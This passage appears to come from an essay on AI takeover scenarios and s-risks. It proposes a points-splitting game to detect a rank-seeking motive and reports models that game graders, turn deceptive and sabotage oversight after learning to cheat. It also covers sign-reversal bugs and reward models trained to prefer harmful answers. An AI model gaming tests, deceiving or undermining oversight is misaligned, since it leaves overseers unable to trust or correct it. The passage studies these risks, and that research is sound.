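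A desire to outrank others could spread in the same way, but only if some of the model's behaviour already showed it and that behaviour tended to score highly. Models might pick up the desire from villains in fiction, and contests against other AIs might reward it, as Kokotajlo's argument about stand-in goals also suggests. But wanting to outrank people doesn't help a model fix a program or prove a theorem, whereas attention to the grader often does.

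### Which motive the evidence favours

The evidence weakly favours indifference. Models mostly talk about enslaving people after researchers have trained them on bad examples. Reward-seeking, by contrast, emerged in a training run meant to improve o3's abilities, and it affected what the model did as well as what it said. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, none of its answers on their main misalignment test counted as malicious, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

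Part of this difference comes from the choice of experiments. Højmark and colleagues could see the model give up honesty for a higher score, while the studies of emergent misalignment mostly asked models questions. None of these experiments let a model give something up for a higher rank, so a rank motive could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A test for a rank motive

Economists measure spite by letting people give up money to make someone else poorer. A similar test could let an AI divide points between itself and another player, where its own points bought something it would otherwise pursue, such as more computing time for its task. Three choices would be enough to separate several of the motives discussed so far:

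| Option A | Option B | An AI that only wants points | An AI that wants nobody above it | An AI that wants a large lead over someone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI gets 10, other player gets 12 | AI gets 8, other player gets 2 | A | B | B |
| AI gets 10, other player gets 5 | AI gets 9, other player gets 1 | A | A | B |
| AI gets 10, other player leaves the game for good | AI gets 9, other player stays and gets 3 | A | A | B |

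The last choice is the closest to human survival, because the AI has to give something up to keep a loser around. A kind AI might also choose B there, but it would choose A in the first two cases, where B hurts the other player. Researchers could increase how many points the AI loses until it switches to A, which would measure how much it values having a subordinate. They could also replace the human player with a simple program. If the AI gave up just as much to stay ahead of the program, its rank motive would give humans little protection.

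A model might recognise such a game as a test and choose whatever it thought the researchers wanted to see. Researchers could use the method of Højmark and colleagues to check for this, training one copy of the model on documents in which graders reward finishing ahead of others and another on documents in which graders reward only the model's own points. If the two copies chose differently, the model would probably be seeking reward. If both kept giving up points to have someone beneath them, that would be much better evidence that the model is motivated by rank than anything a model says about slavery.

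## A design rule for avoiding outcomes worse than extinction

Some of the futures described so far, such as endless rule by someone like O'Brien, seem worse than extinction. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a rule for avoiding them in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Under this rule, an AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to something worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Two designs are close if one simple mistake could turn one into the other.

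Developers of a powerful AI will probably make some mistakes despite their best efforts, so Yudkowsky wants them to choose a design whose simple failures lead to nothing worse than death. Engineers usually try to prevent mistakes without worrying about what a slightly different design would do. For example, nobody minds that a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very similar to one that gives −34.

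### Reversed signs and threats

One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI whose program contains an exact description of human values, a function *V* that gives a high score to futures people would want and a low score to futures they would dread. The AI does whatever leads to the highest *V*. If a programming error or a stray cosmic ray put a minus sign in front of *V*, the AI would do whatever leads to the lowest *V*, which means bringing about what people would hate most. The same error in the pi calculator would make it try to prevent the calculation of digits, which might kill people but wouldn't give it a reason to torment them.

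His other example is extortion. Suppose the sign is correct, but the AI gives in to threats. A rival that wants something from the AI can find the future with the lowest *V* and threaten to bring it about. A better description of human values makes this threat more effective, and the rival might carry it out.

An obvious precaution is to give the AI a decoy, which is something harmless that it rates as worse than anything else, such as a sheet of paper with a particular long number on it. If the AI's goals were reversed, it would fill the universe with these sheets, and extortionists would threaten to print them. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the AI would notice that nobody would print the sheets if it didn't mind them, so it would build successors that don't mind them. A decoy might last longer if it occasionally happened anyway.

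He prefers to leave the dangerous information out of the AI. An early AI would carry out limited tasks, avoid side effects that people hadn't approved, and never contain a full description of human values. If people labelled examples for it, they would give death and fates worse than death the same label. If the sign of its objective were reversed, this AI might still kill everyone, but it would have no way to identify anything worse.

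Yudkowsky doesn't think developers can stay equally far from designs that cause extinction, because the design of an AI powerful enough to save the world is always close to that of one that would destroy it. Far fewer designs would lead to fates worse than death, since most simple goals would result only in people's deaths.

### The sign error of 2019

*Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI accidentally reversed a sign while using human feedback to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. In one experiment, the researchers wanted the model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. The training score combined a reward for text that people would like with a penalty for drifting away from natural language.

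*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains what went wrong. Reversing the score would usually produce gibberish, because the model would gain from drifting away from natural language. But the same bug also reversed the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out for that part:

| | Training score | Text the model learns to write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the researchers wanted | reward − penalty | Fluent and cheerful |
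| Whole score reversed | −reward + penalty | Gibberish |
| What happened | −reward − penalty | Fluent and as bad as possible |

The researchers had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. They suggested a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota assembly line.

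Nobody was hurt, and a small text generator can't do much harm. But the error worked as Yudkowsky feared, because the model used what people had taught it about bad text to produce the worst text.

In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, forum users discussed whether something similar could happen with a powerful AI. One thought there was less than a one-in-a-million chance that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed. He had made this mistake many times, and the system had failed to learn. Another first estimated the chance at about one in 3,000, then lowered this by a factor of ten after hearing his argument. A third thought even one in a million was too high for something so bad, especially since the bug had already occurred once at a major company.

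The best reason for optimism is that a reversed sign shows up early in training, when the AI is still too weak to hide it. This is less reassuring if the AI is already very capable when someone gives it a new goal. The proponent of this argument accepted that objection but doubted developers would build AI that way. Developers now routinely train capable language models further with rewards, which is closer to the dangerous case than he expected.

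A reversal can also be partial. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, studied *reward models*, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. They trained two of them on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, marking the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. Before this training, neither model preferred the harmful answer in any of the 799 test pairs, which contained advice on eight subjects. Afterwards, one model preferred it in 86 to 97 percent of pairs on seven subjects outside its training.

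That model lost only about five points on a standard test of reward models, and still beat the unmodified version of the other model. A developer who relied on the overall score could easily have missed the problem. But the reversal was incomplete. On the question of what an AI would do as ruler of the world, the model preferred the harmful answer only 1 percent of the time after medical training and 18 percent after financial training.

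### Near misses and human-like drives

A reversed sign is an extreme *near miss*, an attempt to give an AI human values that almost succeeds and does more harm than not trying. Brian Tomasik, who writes on the website Reducing Suffering, gives an example from the 2016 US presidential campaign. An aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked whether an email about a hacked account was genuine. A colleague meant to type "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

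Tomasik also imagines people asking an AI to fill the universe with happy minds. The AI gets happiness slightly wrong and creates enormous numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. Their suffering would be accidental, so it would be much less intense than if the AI had aimed for it.

On this account, the risk of a near miss is close to zero if developers don't try to give AI human values, rises as they get better at it, and then falls to zero if they succeed perfectly. Nobody knows where the risk peaks. Tomasik is also unsure whether near misses would cause more suffering overall than AIs with no interest in people. An AI with slightly wrong values might at least refuse to torture anyone, while a paperclip-maximizing AI would simulate people in agony if the results were useful.

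Human social drives in an AI would create the same problem. An AI that cares about people at all, whether it wants to help them or outrank them, is more likely to keep them alive than one that doesn't. But how those people would live depends on details that developers could get wrong. For example, in Byrnes's theory, one setting determines whether an AI enjoys someone's happiness or their pain. One forum user remarked that nothing is closer to a mind capable of torturing humans than another human mind.

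An AI that wants to outrank people is even closer to the outcomes Yudkowsky wants to avoid, because it might make people suffer even without a bug. Leaving spite and the wish to be feared out of a human-like AI would move it further from those outcomes, but it would still be closer to them than an AI that knows nothing about what people feel.

*Thoughts on Human Models* recommends more research on AI that has no information about humans. It argues that the very worst outcomes depend on that information, so a bug is less dangerous in an AI without it. Such an AI would also be worse at manipulating people. But many useful tasks, such as designing a city's transit system, are hard to specify without information about what people want.

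That recommendation has become much harder to follow. *Thoughts on Human Models* notes that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Developers chose human text, so leading AI systems already contain detailed knowledge of what people dread. Developers can still try to keep this knowledge out of the AI's goals, though training on human judgements of good and bad answers puts some of it into those goals.

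### What the rule would rule out

The main objection is that the rule excludes the most hopeful designs. An AI that fully understood and shared human values could do more good than any other, but Yudkowsky warns against building one. Readers of his article also objected that an AI that treats death and worse fates alike wouldn't help a dying patient who begs for death. They added that it is hard to learn what people value without learning what they dislike, since a wish to avoid pain only makes sense in comparison with being in pain.

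Yudkowsky answers that the rule is for early AIs. People could use a limited AI to get through the dangerous period and consider more ambitious designs later. This is sensible if a limited AI is useful enough and no competitor builds an ambitious one first.

Whether the rule is worth following depends on what it gives up. Suppose a good future is worth 1 and extinction 0, and an AI with human values has a 40 percent chance of producing a good future, compared with 30 percent for a limited AI. If the AI with human values also adds a one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome, it is still the better choice unless that outcome is more than 100,000 times as bad as a good future is good. If the added chance is one in a thousand, the threshold falls to 100 times.

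Tomasik makes a similar calculation about suffering alone. If the future will otherwise contain about a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, an AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most that millionth, while a reversed AI would create as much suffering as is physically possible. So teaching an AI to oppose suffering does more harm than good if the chance of reversal is above one in a million, which is within the range the forum users argued over. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled opinion.

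### What counts as an s-risk

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, reserve the term *s-risk* for severe suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) measures the scale against all the suffering we should expect in the future. A future can therefore be mostly happy and still contain an s-risk. In its example, there is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, but the population is so large that ten trillion trillion beings are unhappy.

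DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* separates incidental s-risks, which are side effects of pursuing some other goal, from agential ones, in which someone intends the harm. An indifferent AI could cause incidental suffering if its worker robots or its simulations of Earth's past could feel pain. An AI that wanted people to feel inferior would cause the agential kind.

Keeping a few humans in misery as trophies would be terrible, but it might not be an s-risk. A colony of 10,000 people kept for a million years would live only as many person-years as humanity now lives in 15 months. If the AI bred eight billion subjects and maintained that population for as long, the total would be 800,000 times as large.

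### Comparing survival with extinction

We can compare these outcomes by counting extinction as 0. Let *p* be the chance that people survive, *n* how many live at any time, *t* the number of years, and *s* the value of one person's life for one year. A good year counts as +1, and a year that is as bad as a good year is good counts as −1. Then

expected value = *p* × *s* × *n* × *t*.

Suppose an indifferent AI has a 10 percent chance of leaving 10,000 people alone, and they and their descendants then live well (*s* = 1) for a million years. The expected value is 0.1 × 1 × 10,000 × 1,000,000, or +1 billion. A rank-seeking AI has a 90 percent chance of keeping the same number of people for as long, but in misery (*s* = −1), for an expected value of −9 billion. If that chance were only 10 percent, the expected value would be −1 billion. When *s* is negative, a higher chance of survival lowers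 the expected value.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) has a formula that separates the effect of survival from the effect of how good survival is. Forethought applies it to existential catastrophe, which can include permanent subjugation, but it works for extinction alone. Write *v* for *s* × *n* × *t*, with 0 for the indifferent AI and 1 for the rank-seeking one:

difference = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *v*₀ + *p*₁ × (*v*₁ − *v*₀).

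In billions, this is 0.8 × 10 + 0.9 × (−20) = 8 − 18 = −10. Someone who considered only the chance of survival would count the gain of 8 and miss the loss of 18.

The same mistake can happen without AI. Forethought imagines a world government that would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioweapons but make the future 5 percent worse. Creating it would raise the chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent but lower the expected value from 99 to 95 percent of what a free future would be worth.

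The number of people and the length of time can matter far more than the chance of survival. Raising *p* from 10 to 90 percent multiplies the expected value by nine, while raising the population from 10,000 to eight billion multiplies it by 800,000. If there is a 1 percent chance that an AI keeps eight billion people for a million years in lives slightly worse than nothing (*s* = −0.01), the expected value is −800 billion, nearly 90 times as bad as the miserable colony.

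### Three ways of counting

The formula adds up all lives, whenever they occur. This is called a *total view*, and not everyone accepts it. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly, so it isn't obvious what makes extinction so much worse. Some think the loss of future lives makes it worse, while others care only about people who already exist. Still others think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

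The table compares four outcomes on these views. It assumes that people now alive live for another 40 years if the AI spares them, and that giving priority to suffering means counting it ten times as much as happiness:

| What the AI does | Total view | Only people now alive | Suffering counts ten times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kills everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps 10,000 people in misery for a million years | −10 billion | −400,000 | −100 billion |
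| Keeps 100 million people for a million years, 90 percent living well and 10 percent in misery | +80 trillion | +3.2 billion | −10 trillion |
| Treats all eight billion people well for 40 years, then keeps a million descendants in misery for a million years | −680 billion | +320 billion | −9.68 trillion |

The miserable colony is worse than extinction on all three views, but the ranking of the other outcomes depends on the view. In the divided society, which is similar to the one in which an AI gives some people a better life so that they look up to it, nine people live well for each one who suffers. This is by far the best outcome on the total view, but it is a hundred times as bad as the miserable colony if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the amount of happiness that makes up for a given amount of suffering a *normative exchange rate*.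 Anyone whose exchange rate is below nine would rank the divided society above extinction.

In the last outcome, the AI is kind to everyone now alive and cruel to their descendants. Someone who cares only about people alive today would welcome it. But if the AI used advanced medicine to keep those same people alive and suffering for a million years, all of their suffering would matter on that view too.

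Multiplying each figure by the chance of the outcome accounts for uncertainty. Raising the chance of the divided society from 10 to 90 percent then gains 64 trillion on the total view, but loses 8 trillion if suffering counts ten times as much. So people who agree on every fact about a rank-seeking AI could still disagree about whether it would be better than one that kills everyone.

Counting extinction as 0 also ignores what the AI might do afterward. An indifferent AI that killed everyone might build minds that suffer, perhaps in far greater numbers than any human population. Human extinction would then be followed by an s-risk, and the comparison would depend on what each AI built as well as on what it did to people.

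### The hope of recovery

As long as people are alive, their situation might improve. Suppose the 10,000 people in the miserable colony regain their freedom after half a million years, grow back to eight billion, and live well for the other half million. That would add about 4,000 trillion years of good life, a benefit 400,000 times as large as the harm from a million years of misery. On the total view, the colony is better than extinction if the chance of such a recovery is above about one in 400,000. If suffering counts ten times as much, the chance has to be above one in 40,000. For someone who counts only people now alive, the recovery would come too late to matter.

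Lock-in weakens this argument, since an AI that never ages and has no outside enemies could remove nearly every way for its rule to end. But the argument fails only if the AI is extremely thorough. Even a one-in-100-billion chance of escape each year adds up to one in 100,000 over a million years, which is enough for the argument to hold on the total view.

But if the AI instead decided halfway through to breed eight billion miserable subjects, the loss would be as large as the gain from recovery. The hope of recovery therefore favours survival only if recovery is more likely than such an expansion. An AI that wanted as many subordinates as possible would have a reason to expand the colony but none to free it. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares reducing the risk of extinction to buying lottery tickets, some of which have terrible prizes.

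### Whether a kind keeper is good enough

People might also survive under an AI that treats them well. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this would be a disaster even if the AI were kind.

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. This is domination even if the power is never used. A dog with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only as long as the owner allows it. Sparrow thinks people under a friendly AI would be in the same position, with a strong incentive to please the AI and unable to deal with it as equals.

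Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even under a friendly AI that interfered only for their good, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. In his view, citizens are free under a government only if they can challenge its power and, in the end, overthrow it, which people couldn't do to a superintelligence. Even if the AI were certain never to want to harm anyone, people would still depend on what it wanted. Sparrow thinks they would be free only if the AI *could not* act against them, and he doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence with such a limit.

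Sparrow is right that these people would be unfree, but they wouldn't necessarily be better off dead. Many people live under dictators they can't remove and still value their lives. In the formula, losing freedom might lower the value of a good year from 1 to 0.5, but extinction would be better only if the value fell below 0. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. His argument is mainly a reason not to build a superintelligence, and it is much stronger as that than as a reason to prefer extinction.

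It also identifies the practical danger that kindness might not last. If a kind AI has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of turning cruel, the people it keeps will probably be fine for their whole lives. But over a million years it is almost certain to turn cruel, and their descendants will have no way to stop it.

### What people say they would prefer

Nobody seems to have surveyed people directly on whether they would prefer extinction or subjugation. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction. Most thought humanity should prevent it, but they didn't see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone and lets the survivors recover. This suggests that many people don't give much weight to the loss of future generations. It is only weak evidence of how people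 view subjugation, in which survivors might never recover.

Two surveys about AI come closer. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked how likely and how harmful an AI dystopia would be, with examples such as constant surveillance and extreme poverty. It asked the same about a collapse of civilisation, but a collapse would leave some people alive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Because the question combines the two, we can't tell from the answers which the researchers consider more likely, or which they would rather avoid.
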